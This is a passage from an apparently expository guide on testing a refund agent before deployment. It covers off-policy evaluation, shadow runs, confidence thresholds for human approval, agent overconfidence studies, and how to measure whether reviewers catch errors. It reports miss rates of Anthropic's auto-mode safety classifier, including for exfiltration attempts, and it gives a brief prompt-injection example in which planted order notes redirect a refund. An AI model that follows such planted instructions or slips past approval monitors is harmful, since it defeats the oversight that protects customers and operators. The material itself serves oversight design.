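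Before release, a company can pay testers to try to cheat the agent. It can also check how the number of false claims changed the last time it relaxed a rule for its clerks. The testers may find a wording that works, but they can't show how many customers will use it.

### The outcome of an action nobody took

When a clerk refunds a faulty kettle that the agent would have replaced, the retailer learns what the refund cost and whether the customer bought anything again, but it can't find out what a replacement would have led to. The blind judge can confirm that both decisions were acceptable but can't tell which was cheaper.

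Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied this problem in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, using the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They point out that replaying old data answers a "what if" question only if the team knows every step between its change and the outcome it measures. An image classifier meets this condition, because the team can run the new classifier on old images and compare its answers with the recorded labels. With adverts and refunds, one of the steps is a person's reaction, and Bottou and colleagues note that designers lack a full account of how users behave.

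They avoid having to model that person by giving different weights to recorded outcomes. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new way of choosing actions would have performed from records made under an old one. The basic formula, called the inverse-propensity estimator, is

V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here n is the number of recorded requests, and Σ means the sum over all of them. For request i, xᵢ is what was known about it, aᵢ is the action taken and rᵢ is the measured outcome, such as the cost. The propensity, π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ), is the probability that the old system would choose that action for that request, and π_new is the same probability for the new agent. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old system to choose the recorded action, that request counts twice.

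In an invented example, the old system handled 100 similar kettle claims by choosing at random between a refund (80% of the time) and a replacement (20%). The new agent would choose refunds 30% of the time and replacements 70%.

| Action | Recorded cases | Average cost | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 80 | $50 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 80 × $50 × 0.375 / 100 = $15.00 |
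| Replacement | 20 | $35 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 20 × $35 × 3.5 / 100 = $24.50 |

The new agent would cost an estimated $39.50 per claim, compared with $47 for the old system. The retailer didn't have to let the new agent act to get this estimate.

Now suppose the old system never sent replacements. All 100 records are refunds, each with a weight of 0.3, and the formula gives $15. This estimate is too low because it treats the 70% of cases in which the agent would send a replacement as costing nothing. More data from the old system would not correct the error, since those records would all be refunds too.

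The average weight should be about 1, but here it is 0.3, a sign that the estimate is incomplete. Bottou and colleagues use the missing part to calculate a range. If no claim can cost more than $100, the missing 70% adds between $0 and $70, so the true cost is between $15 and $85. Refunding everybody costs $50, so the retailer still can't tell which policy is cheaper.

Actions that the old system rarely took cause a milder version of the same problem. If it sent replacements 1% of the time, each one gets a weight of 70. In 100 records, a single replacement would then add $14 to the estimate if it cost $20, and $56 if it cost $80. Bottou and colleagues leave out the cases with the largest weights and widen the range to allow for what they left out.

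The weights also multiply across steps. If the weight is 3.5 at each of four writes, an episode in which all four match the new agent's choices counts as about 150 episodes. With the retailer's 300 multi-write requests, the estimate would soon depend on a few records.

It also requires knowing why the old system chose as it did, and clerks don't choose at random. Bottou and colleagues give the example of two treatments for kidney stones. The less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat. Similarly, if clerks tend to send replacements to customers who are already angry, replacements will look worse than they are, and the order record may not show which customers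 were angry.

The remedy is to randomise some decisions. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the minimum score that an advert needed for a prominent place on the page, and used 22 million result pages collected over five weeks to estimate the effects of other minimum scores. The estimates closely matched the results measured on a separate group of pages with the minimum about 18% lower. The randomisation had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. But the estimates became much less certain for minimums outside the range they had tried, and they framed their question as what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

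The retailer could ask its clerks to send a replacement in a random 20% of the cases where its policy allows either decision. That would be fair to customers and would supply the missing records. The retailer has far fewer requests than Bing, so it could compare only a few common actions this way. The method also wouldn't suit actions such as cancelling bulk shipments, which no retailer would do at random.

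### Copies, rollbacks and previews

Engineers have several ways to run more of a write operation without letting it reach a customer. None of these methods shows how people would react, or how the results of a refund would have differed from those of a replacement. The table shows how the methods can help with the other gaps.

| Remedy | Later steps | Refusals, locks and duplicates | Connected systems |
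|---|---|---|---|
| Test target | Real software with copied data | Those that the copied software produces | Only those the team also copied |
| Database branch | Database steps only | Database rules and permissions | None outside the database |
| Rolled-back transaction | Database steps only | Database rules, and live locks if the team uses the live database | None that wait for the final save |
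| Provider test mode | Payment steps only | Errors that the provider can simulate | The retailer's programs, but no bank |
| Preview | Planned steps, with some values unknown | Whatever the tool checks in advance | Only those the tool manages |

A test target reveals the most if the team copies the order, payment and courier systems together, but the copy is hard to keep up to date. If the team restores it before each episode, the test won't catch an agent that pays the same customer again when she writes a second time. Without restores, the copy diverges from the live orders as the agent and the clerks make different decisions. The retailer could restore it before most episodes and let it run for a day when testing for duplicate payments. GitHub advises keeping such a target small and disposable so that it doesn't become a second system that people rely on.

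A database branch is a writable copy of a database that shares its unchanged data with the original. Because a branch takes little time and space to create, each episode can have its own. When the agent cancels an order, the order record in the branch changes, and the agent's next read shows the change. But the branch doesn't receive changes made to the live database after the branch is created, so the agent won't see an edit a clerk makes a minute later. The branch also contains real customer data unless the team removes it.

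A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. The team can let the agent make its changes inside one, inspect the result, and then roll it back so that nothing is saved. Doing this on the live database tests the agent against current data and real locks, but it's risky. The open transaction may lock the order, and a clerk who tries to change that order then has to wait until the transaction ends. The agent's account also needs permission to write, which removes the shadow run's second barrier. If a programming error saves the transaction, the changes become real, and even a rollback can't undo an email or payment sent in the meantime. Running the transactions on a copy avoids these dangers but doesn't test the agent against live locks.

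A provider's test mode lets the retailer test the agent against the provider's own software instead of an imitation the retailer built. Stripe offers test cards that trigger chosen payment failures, but its sandbox sends nothing to real banks or card networks and by default sends customers no email. The sandbox also has no access to live payments, so the retailer must create a test copy of each original payment before the agent can refund it there. Stripe warns that changing some settings in its older test mode can change them in live mode too.

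Test modes are also a poor guide to live capacity. Stripe allows 25 requests per second in its sandbox and 100 in live mode, and discourages load testing in the sandbox. *Rate limit*, from the instalment-payment company Klarna, explains that its test environment has deliberately low limits so that developers can trigger them easily. The retailer can therefore check whether the agent slows down when it hits a limit, but not whether the live limits are high enough for its busiest day.

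A preview lists the changes a tool would make without making them. Terraform, a program that engineers use to set up servers and networks, has a well-developed preview. *terraform plan command*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, explains that the program reads the current state, compares it with the state the engineer wants and proposes changes. The preview can't show values that don't exist yet. If one component needs the identification number of another that Terraform hasn't created, the preview shows "(known after apply)" instead of the number, as HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* explains.

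The retailer could apply this idea to the 300 multi-write requests. After a blocked cancellation, the shadow run could mark the refund amount as unknown until the cancellation goes through, rather than use an invented figure. The judge would then see which parts of the agent's plan depend on unknown results.

Terraform's previews can still be wrong. HashiCorp tells engineers to check again before applying a plan, because somebody may have changed the system in the meantime. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* adds that Terraform can't detect changes to things it doesn't manage, and its *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes previews that list changes which then don't happen. Making a preview also has a side effect, because by default Terraform locks its record of the system while it prepares one, so that two people don't change the record at once.

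### When a shadow run might be enough

Someone who wants to release the agent quickly might object that most of these problems concern complicated cases. The 1,700 single-write requests have no later steps to go wrong, a mistake costs at most $80, and the retailer can correct it afterwards. On this view, a good shadow run is all the evidence the retailer needs for these requests.

That is a fair argument for internal notes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent writes 2,000 notes a week, the shadow run puts its error rate at no more than 2%, and correcting a wrong note costs $2 of staff time. The loss is then at most about $80 a week, and building a test target to reduce it would waste money. The retailer only needs to make sure that no program acts on the notes and that the agent won't later rely on a wrong one.

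Card refunds are harder to defend. They take a single write, but Stripe lets businesses cancel only some of them, by hand and within a short time. A single write can also go wrong in ways that shadow mode never shows. If half of the 34 weekly refunds that the payment service refuses, delays or fails to confirm led to a second payment, the retailer would make 17 wrong refunds and lose $1,360 a week, enough on its own to use up its whole limit.

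Still, a small number of real refunds would reveal those double payments, which more time in shadow mode would not. A fault that affects every refund, such as paying $40 as 40 cents, shows up in the first one. A fault that affects 1% of refunds has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300, which would include about three bad payments and cost the retailer $240. For small single-write refunds, the retailer should therefore test the payment tool on a test target, finish the shadow run required by its criterion sheet and move on to real refunds under tight caps. Finding a 1% fault in bulk cancellations this way would cost about $6,000, so the copies and previews are worth building first for those.

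## Setting the confidence threshold for human approval

Once the refund agent starts paying real refunds, the retailer has to decide which ones a clerk should review before payment. The right approval threshold depends on how much reviews and mistakes cost. The shadow run can help settle the separate question of whether the agent's confidence scores are reliable enough to use for this decision.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

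Let p be the probability that a proposed action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a review and r the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer stops. If the agent acts alone, the average cost is

(1 − p)L.

If a human reviews the proposal first, the retailer pays for the review and for any mistake the reviewer misses:

c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L.

Acting alone is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second. Subtracting (1 − r)(1 − p)L from both leaves r(1 − p)L < c, and therefore

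p > 1 − c/(rL).

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out how a pattern-recognition system should balance the errors it makes against the cases it declines to decide.

Suppose reviewing a refund costs $2 (c) and a wrong refund costs $80 (L). If reviewers catch every mistake, the threshold is 1 − 2/80 = 0.975. Without a review, a refund that is 98% likely to be right loses $1.60 on average, which is less than the cost of the review. At 97% the average loss is $2.40, so the review is worth it.

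Suppose reviewers catch only 60% of mistakes. The threshold drops to 1 − 2/48 = 0.958, so the agent acts alone more often even though it hasn't improved. With a perfect reviewer, a refund that is 96% likely to be right costs the retailer $2. With the weaker reviewer, it costs an average of $3.28 if reviewed and $3.20 if not, so the retailer is worse off either way. At a catch rate of 2.5%, the threshold would be zero, and an agent following the formula would pay refunds that are almost certainly wrong without review. The formula compares only reviewing and not reviewing, but a retailer with weak reviewers has other options, such as improving the review or narrowing what the agent may do.

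Reviewers also reject some actions that were right. If they reject a share f of the right proposals and each rejection costs W, reviewing costs an extra pfW on average, and the threshold becomes

p > (rL − c)/(rL + fW).

Suppose clerks reject 5% of good refunds, and each rejection costs $20 in complaints and repeated work (invented figures). The threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.963 if clerks catch every bad refund, and from 0.958 to 0.939 if they catch 60%. If customers dislike waiting for a clerk, the cost of the delay should be included in c, which lowers the threshold further.

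Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* sets a reliability target and minimizes the cost of reaching it. That cost is the model's cost plus the cost of a human review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed. This approach suits a company that can't put a price on a mistake, but someone still has to justify the target.

### Where the scores come from

The formula requires a probability, but an agent's confidence score may not be one. The easiest score to get is stated confidence, where the team asks the agent how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model.

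With repeated sampling, the team runs the agent several times on the same request, with its writes blocked, and uses the share of runs that propose the same action as the confidence score. With ten runs, the score moves in steps of 0.1, so it can't distinguish 0.975 from 0.99. An agent that misreads the returns policy the same way every time still gets a perfect score.

Agreement between different models can mislead too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to predict, before starting, whether they would complete each of 100 difficult coding tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

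A separate classifier can also estimate the chance of success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one from token probabilities, the probabilities a language model assigns to each fragment of text as it writes. They condensed each episode into 48 features, such as how these probabilities changed from step to step, and trained a simple statistical model to turn the features into a score. Training requires episodes with known outcomes, but a few hundred were enough for the simple model to beat more complex ones on one benchmark.

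Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that stated confidence is the only measure of confidence available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces. That seems too strong, because Zhang and colleagues obtained token probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and any customer can run an agent twice and compare the results.

### Testing the scores on shadow data

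Confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed success rates, so about 90% of actions scored 0.9 are right. They discriminate if right actions tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. An agent that is right 99% of the time and scores everything 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its scores to choose which refunds to review.

The retailer can test both properties using the score saved with each proposal in the shadow run and a blind judge's verdict. Suppose the retailer has judged 2,000 randomly chosen single-write proposals and found 22 wrong. It groups the proposals by score (all figures are invented).

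| Score | Proposals | Average score | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 1,500 | 0.995 | 3 | 99.8% |
| 0.975 to 0.99 | 300 | 0.983 | 9 | 97.0% |
| 0.95 to 0.975 | 100 | 0.963 | 4 | 96.0% |
| Below 0.95 | 100 | 0.800 | 6 | 94.0% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the agent's scores and the share of proposals that were right, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is only about 0.011, and most of that comes from the bottom row, where the scores were too low and the only harm is some unnecessary reviewing. But the costly error is in the second row, where the scores were above the 0.975 threshold and only 97.0% of the proposals were right. By the cost rule, a clerk should have reviewed them.

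Nine mistakes in 300 cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%, so the retailer can't be sure which side of the threshold this group belongs on. But a wrong choice this close to the threshold costs little. If the true accuracy is 97.0%, skipping the review costs an extra 40 cents per refund.

To draw the curve of error against coverage, the retailer sorts the proposals from the highest score to the lowest. For each threshold, it calculates the coverage (the share of actions the agent would take without asking) and the error rate among those actions. It can use the same data to calculate each threshold's total cost for the 2,000 proposals, including the cost of reviews and of mistakes that reviewers miss.

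| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong refunds paid without review | Error rate among unreviewed refunds | Cost if clerks catch all mistakes | Cost if clerks catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0% | 0 | None paid | $4,000 | $4,704 |
| 0.99 | 75% | 3 | 0.20% | $1,240 | $1,848 |
| 0.975 | 90% | 12 | 0.67% | $1,360 | $1,680 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 16 | 0.84% | $1,480 | $1,672 |
| Review nothing | 100% | 22 | 1.10% | $1,760 | $1,760 |

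With perfect reviewers, the cheapest threshold in the table is 0.99. The formula gave 0.975, but it treated a score of 0.98 as a 98% chance of being correct. With the weaker reviewers, the cheapest threshold is 0.95, and the retailer then pays about 18 wrong refunds instead of 3.

If the scores didn't help predict errors, the error rate would stay near 1.1% at every level of coverage. The retailer should also try sorting the proposals by a simple measure such as refund size. If that works just as well, the retailer doesn't need the scores.

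Picking the best of several thresholds overstates how well it performs, just as picking the best of several agents does, so the retailer should choose the threshold on half the data and check it on the other half. The retailer also needs accurate verdicts. Zhang and colleagues used a model as the judge and found that it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. Even a 5% error rate in the verdicts is too high for the retailer to establish whether an agent is right in 97.5% of cases.

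### How well agents recognise their own mistakes

The published test closest to the refund agent is by Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence at the end. All the agents were severely overconfident. For most of them, dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence improved accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

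The paper's main text is more favorable than its detailed results, reporting noticeable improvements in calibration among recent models and generally better discrimination on these tasks. Both can be true if the models started from a low level, and 26 tasks are too few to draw precise curves. The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026, so later ones may do better. On a second benchmark, which covers general research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, so a retailer can't assume that calibration measured on other tasks will hold for its own.

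Kaddour and colleagues found larger gaps between predicted and actual success in coding. After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success in 73% of cases, but the true rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical rescaling reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change how proposals rank, so a success still had only a 58% chance of scoring higher than a failure, compared with 50% for guessing.

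Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by more in the episodes that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). A falling score is therefore weak grounds for stopping an episode. Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating worked better, but they still gave 45% of failed tasks at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72%.

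Trained scores do better than stated confidence, at least on calibration. On a set of very hard exam questions, the classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence. But the probability that it scored a success above a failure was only 64%, compared with 61% for stated confidence. On tasks that an agent nearly always fails, a score can be well calibrated simply by always being low.

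Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. Before training, the scores were close to chance. After training, a step from a successful episode scored higher than one from a failed episode 68% to 85% of the time, depending on the environment. But a formula using only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three environments. The refund agent's score might likewise reflect little more than whether a request needs several writes, which the retailer can see without the score.

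The agents in these studies failed far more often than the refund agent. Because the refund agent is right 98.9% of the time, it can be overconfident by at most 1.1 points on average, not 40. The weak discrimination is more worrying, because the retailer relies on the scores to pick out the 22 mistakes among 2,000 proposals.

### Errors over a whole episode

A threshold that is reasonable for one write can be too low for four in a row. If each write has an error rate e and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in k writes is

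1 − (1 − e)^k.

If each write has a 1% chance of being wrong, an episode with four writes fails 3.9% of the time, and one with 20 fails 18%. If four writes each just pass a confidence threshold of 0.975, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is wrong.

Real errors are rarely independent. Zhang and colleagues describe how an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can make every later step wrong while the agent remains confident in its result. At a given error rate, fewer episodes fail when errors cluster in the same ones. With four writes per episode and a 1% error rate for each write, the share of failed episodes is between 1%, when all the errors occur in the same episodes, and 4%, when no two do. The retailer can measure the actual share only by judging whole episodes.

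Under the retailer's criterion sheet, an episode fails if any write is wrong. To keep failures below 1% in four-write episodes with independent errors, each write has to be right about 99.75% of the time. The retailer could instead have the agent score its whole plan before the first write and send low-scoring plans to a clerk. One $2 review would then replace up to four. If a later result forces the agent to change the plan, it has to score the new version too.

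### Letting the data choose the threshold

The retailer may prefer to start from an error rate it can accept. Conformal risk control turns that rate into a threshold and guarantees the result under certain conditions. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the basic theorem, and *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives a compact version of the rule.

Take n judged cases. For each possible threshold, give a case a loss of 1 if the agent would have acted alone and been wrong, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Then choose the lowest threshold for which

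(total loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable rate. The extra 1 treats the next, unseen case as if it were a mistake. With a threshold chosen this way, the expected loss on that next case is at most α.

With the retailer's 2,000 judged proposals and α = 0.5%, the rule allows up to nine unreviewed mistakes. A threshold of 0.99 would have let through three, while 0.975 would have let through 12. The retailer could try values between the two to find the lowest threshold that meets the limit.

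*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, over the judged cases as well as the new one. If many retailers each judged 2,000 cases, their error rates would average at most 0.5%, but some would have a higher rate without knowing it. This is why 999 clean cases are enough for an α of 0.1%, while a 95% upper bound at the same level takes about 3,000. The 95% bound is the better choice for a promotion decision because the retailer makes that decision only once.

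The basic method also requires a loss that never increases when the threshold rises. The number of unreviewed mistakes meets this condition, but the error rate among unreviewed refunds may not, because a higher threshold can send a larger share of the correct refunds to review than of the wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases.

Losses can also be measured in dollars, provided there is a largest possible loss, which then replaces the 1 in the numerator. Suppose the retailer accepts an average loss of 50 cents per request. If the threshold covers only refunds, where the largest loss is $80, the retailer needs at least 159 judged cases, even if all are clean. If it also covers bulk cancellations, which are rare but can lose up to $2,000 each, the retailer needs at least 3,999 cases, about 25 times as many, before it can use the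 threshold even for refunds.

The theorem assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that the next request could equally well have been among those already judged. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this assumption may not hold in practice. It won't hold for the retailer if dishonest customers learn which claims the agent pays, or if a provider updates the model. The retailer would then have to judge new cases and choose the threshold again.

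### A published example: Claude Code's auto mode

Companies rarely publish how often their approval systems make mistakes, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does. In auto mode, a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether to approve the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so it has to judge the actions themselves.

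The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on real and artificial cases.

| What Anthropic measured | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among real tool calls by employees | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
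| Misses among real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the first has flagged. It can release those actions but can't catch anything the first stage missed, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Each column shows one operating point on the curve of misses against false alarms.

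The 17% is 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it may be an average over several runs, though Anthropic doesn't explain it. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

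If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous (a rate invented for illustration), 100,000 actions reaching the classifier would include 100 dangerous ones and 99,900 safe ones.

| Result per 100,000 actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Safe actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocked actions that are dangerous | 1.1% | 17% |

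Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about five out of six blocked actions would be safe, because safe actions are so much more common than dangerous ones. If there are 100 dangerous actions and the true miss rate is between 8% and 30%, between 8 and 30 of them would get through.

The second stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms and adds about 10 misses, or roughly 780 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If a perfect reviewer had to check every blocked action for $2, the second stage would save money as long as a missed action cost less than about $1,560. Under those assumptions, a retailer would want both stages for $80 refunds and only the cautious first stage for $2,000 cancellations. But the break-even figure is very uncertain with only 52 cases, and a false alarm in auto mode usually costs less than a review because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries a safer approach.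 The system escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic considers the 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve each action. It says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar classifier in the coding tool Cursor. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use and on artificial dangerous cases, but they don't report a miss rate. A classifier that blocked 4% of actions at random would also cause few interruptions, so outsiders can't use these figures to judge the trade-off between interrupting users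 and missing dangerous actions.

Gomes and McPeak ran the classifier on the same case repeatedly. When the results were split, such as six allowed and four blocked, they usually found that the classifier's instructions were unclear. The retailer can usefully run the same check on proposals that score close to its threshold.

### When the type of action should decide

For a bulk cancellation, the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 2/2,000 = 0.999, which matches the 0.1% failure limit the retailer has already chosen. Testing that limit would require about 3,000 clean cases, all with scores above the threshold. At four bulk cancellations a week (an invented rate), collecting them would take more than 14 years.

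Reviewing all four bulk cancellations costs $8 a week. A single wrong cancellation costs $2,000, as much as nearly five years of these reviews. Using a confidence score to skip some reviews would save the retailer very little, so every bulk cancellation should need a clerk's approval, however confident the agent is.

At the other extreme, suppose a wrong internal note costs $2 to correct, the same as a review. The threshold is then zero, and the agent can write notes without approval, whatever their score. A score is useful mainly for actions between these extremes, where a mistake costs clearly more than a review and the retailer sees enough cases to test the threshold. If the curve of error against coverage is flat even for these actions, the retailer should use the type of action, not the score, to decide which ones need approval.

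A fixed rule is also better when nobody can reasonably estimate the harm of a mistake in money, as when the agent sends one customer's address to another, or when the same fault can distort both the action and the confidence score. If an instruction planted in the order notes gets the agent to refund a different card, it may also make the agent confident that the refund is correct. A rule that allows refunds only to the original card doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

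Companies that run agents combine the two approaches. In auto mode, read-only tools and edits to files within the user's project skip the classifier, which judges most other actions. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) explain that Nubank's customer-service agents hand a conversation to a human when confidence is low. But the bank doesn't let the agents make irrevocable decisions about credit or debt at any level of confidence. Gupta and colleagues don't report the threshold or how they tested the confidence scores.

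For the refund agent, the rules might look like this (all losses are invented, and the formula assumes perfect reviewers).

| Write | Loss from one mistake | Threshold from the formula | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | $2 | 0 | No approval |
| Courier booking | $10 | 0.80 | No approval, because nearly all bookings would pass |
| Message promising money | Hard to price | None | Only wording that the retailer has approved in advance |
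| Card refund, single write | $80 | 0.975 | Approval below 0.99, because the shadow data showed overconfidence between 0.975 and 0.99 |
| Several writes without a bulk cancellation | $80 or more | At least 0.975 for the whole plan | Approval of every plan until the retailer has tested plan scores |
| Bulk cancellation | $2,000 | 0.999 | Approval every time |

If clerks catch only 60% of mistakes, the rules for notes, courier bookings and bulk cancellations stay the same, but the cheapest threshold for single refunds would drop from 0.99 to 0.95. The retailer would then have to decide whether to accept the extra wrong refunds or improve the clerks' review.

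## Checking that human approval catches errors

The value of an approval step depends on the share of errors it catches. Suppose the retailer chooses a threshold that gives 80% coverage, so clerks review 400 of the 2,000 weekly requests. If the requests resemble the proposals in the shadow run, about 16 of those 400 will be wrong, along with about 6 of the other 1,600 (these and all later refund figures are invented). The reviews cost $800 a week, and stopping all 16 mistakes would save $1,280. The step therefore covers its cost only if clerks catch at least 62.5% of the wrong proposals they review, and a log of their approvals doesn't show whether they do.

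*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, accordingly treats human review as a control that needs testing itself.

### Three ways to measure the catch rate

The most direct method is to put known wrong proposals, called seeded errors, into the clerks' normal queue. Software must block these refunds even if a clerk approves them. If the retailer seeds 50 errors and clerks stop 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. The approval step would lose about $210 a week at the low end of that interval and gain about $130 at the high end. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 370 seeded errors.

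*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes precedents in other fields for testing reviewers with cases whose answers are already known. American airport screeners see fake weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results. The paper also warns that these tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. No AI company appears to have published such a test of the people who review its agents' work, although Anthropic has published a miss rate for the classifier in auto mode.

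Seeded errors can also be too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers, but AI reviewers caught the first versions too easily, so it had to delete text to make harder ones. The retailer can take realistic errors from the agent's own failures in replay and shadow mode, including some where a fact is missing, such as yesterday's refund. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its errors as subtle, clear or blatant and included clean copies to count false alarms. The retailer also needs graded errors and clean cases, because a clerk who rejects everything would catch every error and only the clean cases would reveal the false alarms.

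Seeded errors should be added slowly because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains. Adding fifty in one week would raise the share of wrong proposals from 4% to about 15%, which might make the clerks unusually alert. Adding five a week for ten weeks would raise it only to about 5%.

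A second method is to have another clerk review a sample without seeing the first decision. The retailer can then estimate the first clerk's catch rate as the share of the real mistakes found by the second clerk that the first also stopped. This method uses real errors, but the retailer would need about 1,250 second reviews to include 50 of them, which would cost $2,500. Reviewing 50 seeded errors costs $100, plus the work of writing them.

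Double review also assumes that the two clerks miss different things. Say half the mistakes are obvious and each clerk catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and each catches 30%. The true catch rate is 60%, but the method gives

(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) / 0.6 = 75%.

The estimate is too high because the mistakes that the second clerk finds are mostly the obvious ones.

The retailer can also compare approvals with later complaints, reversed payments and stock counts. This takes little work, but a customer who received $40 too much seldom complains. If clerks stopped 10 wrong refunds and the retailer later found 2 more that they had approved, the catch rate would be at most 83% (10 of 12), and possibly far lower.

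### What a high approval rate leaves open

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 93% if 7% of the proposals were bad.

Two refund clerks could have the same approval rate but catch very different shares of the wrong proposals. If each reviews 400 proposals, of which 16 are wrong, and rejects 28, both have an approval rate of 93%. But if the first clerk rejects 10 wrong proposals and 18 right ones, the catch rate is 63%, while if the second rejects 1 wrong proposal and 27 right ones, it is 6%.

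Users' own accounts are more worrying. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed a very small sample of 16 agent users and found that only 3 read approval prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. The retailer therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the agent needs less review.

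### More trust or less scrutiny?

Experienced Claude Code users choose full auto-approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often (about 9% of turns, compared with 5%). Anthropic sees this as growing trust combined with active monitoring.

That reading has some support, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and also found that they monitored agents in real time, as well as setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing its work afterwards.

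The figures are also consistent with people simply checking less. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a setting.

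Each reading may be true of some users. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes each group noticed, which neither rate measures. Anthropic argues for ensuring that people can intervene when it matters, rather than requiring them to approve every action. That works better for code, which a developer can test before release, than for a refund made in one payment, which reaches the customer before a clerk can interrupt.

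### What controlled studies have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the form will probably lower the share of errors the clerk catches.

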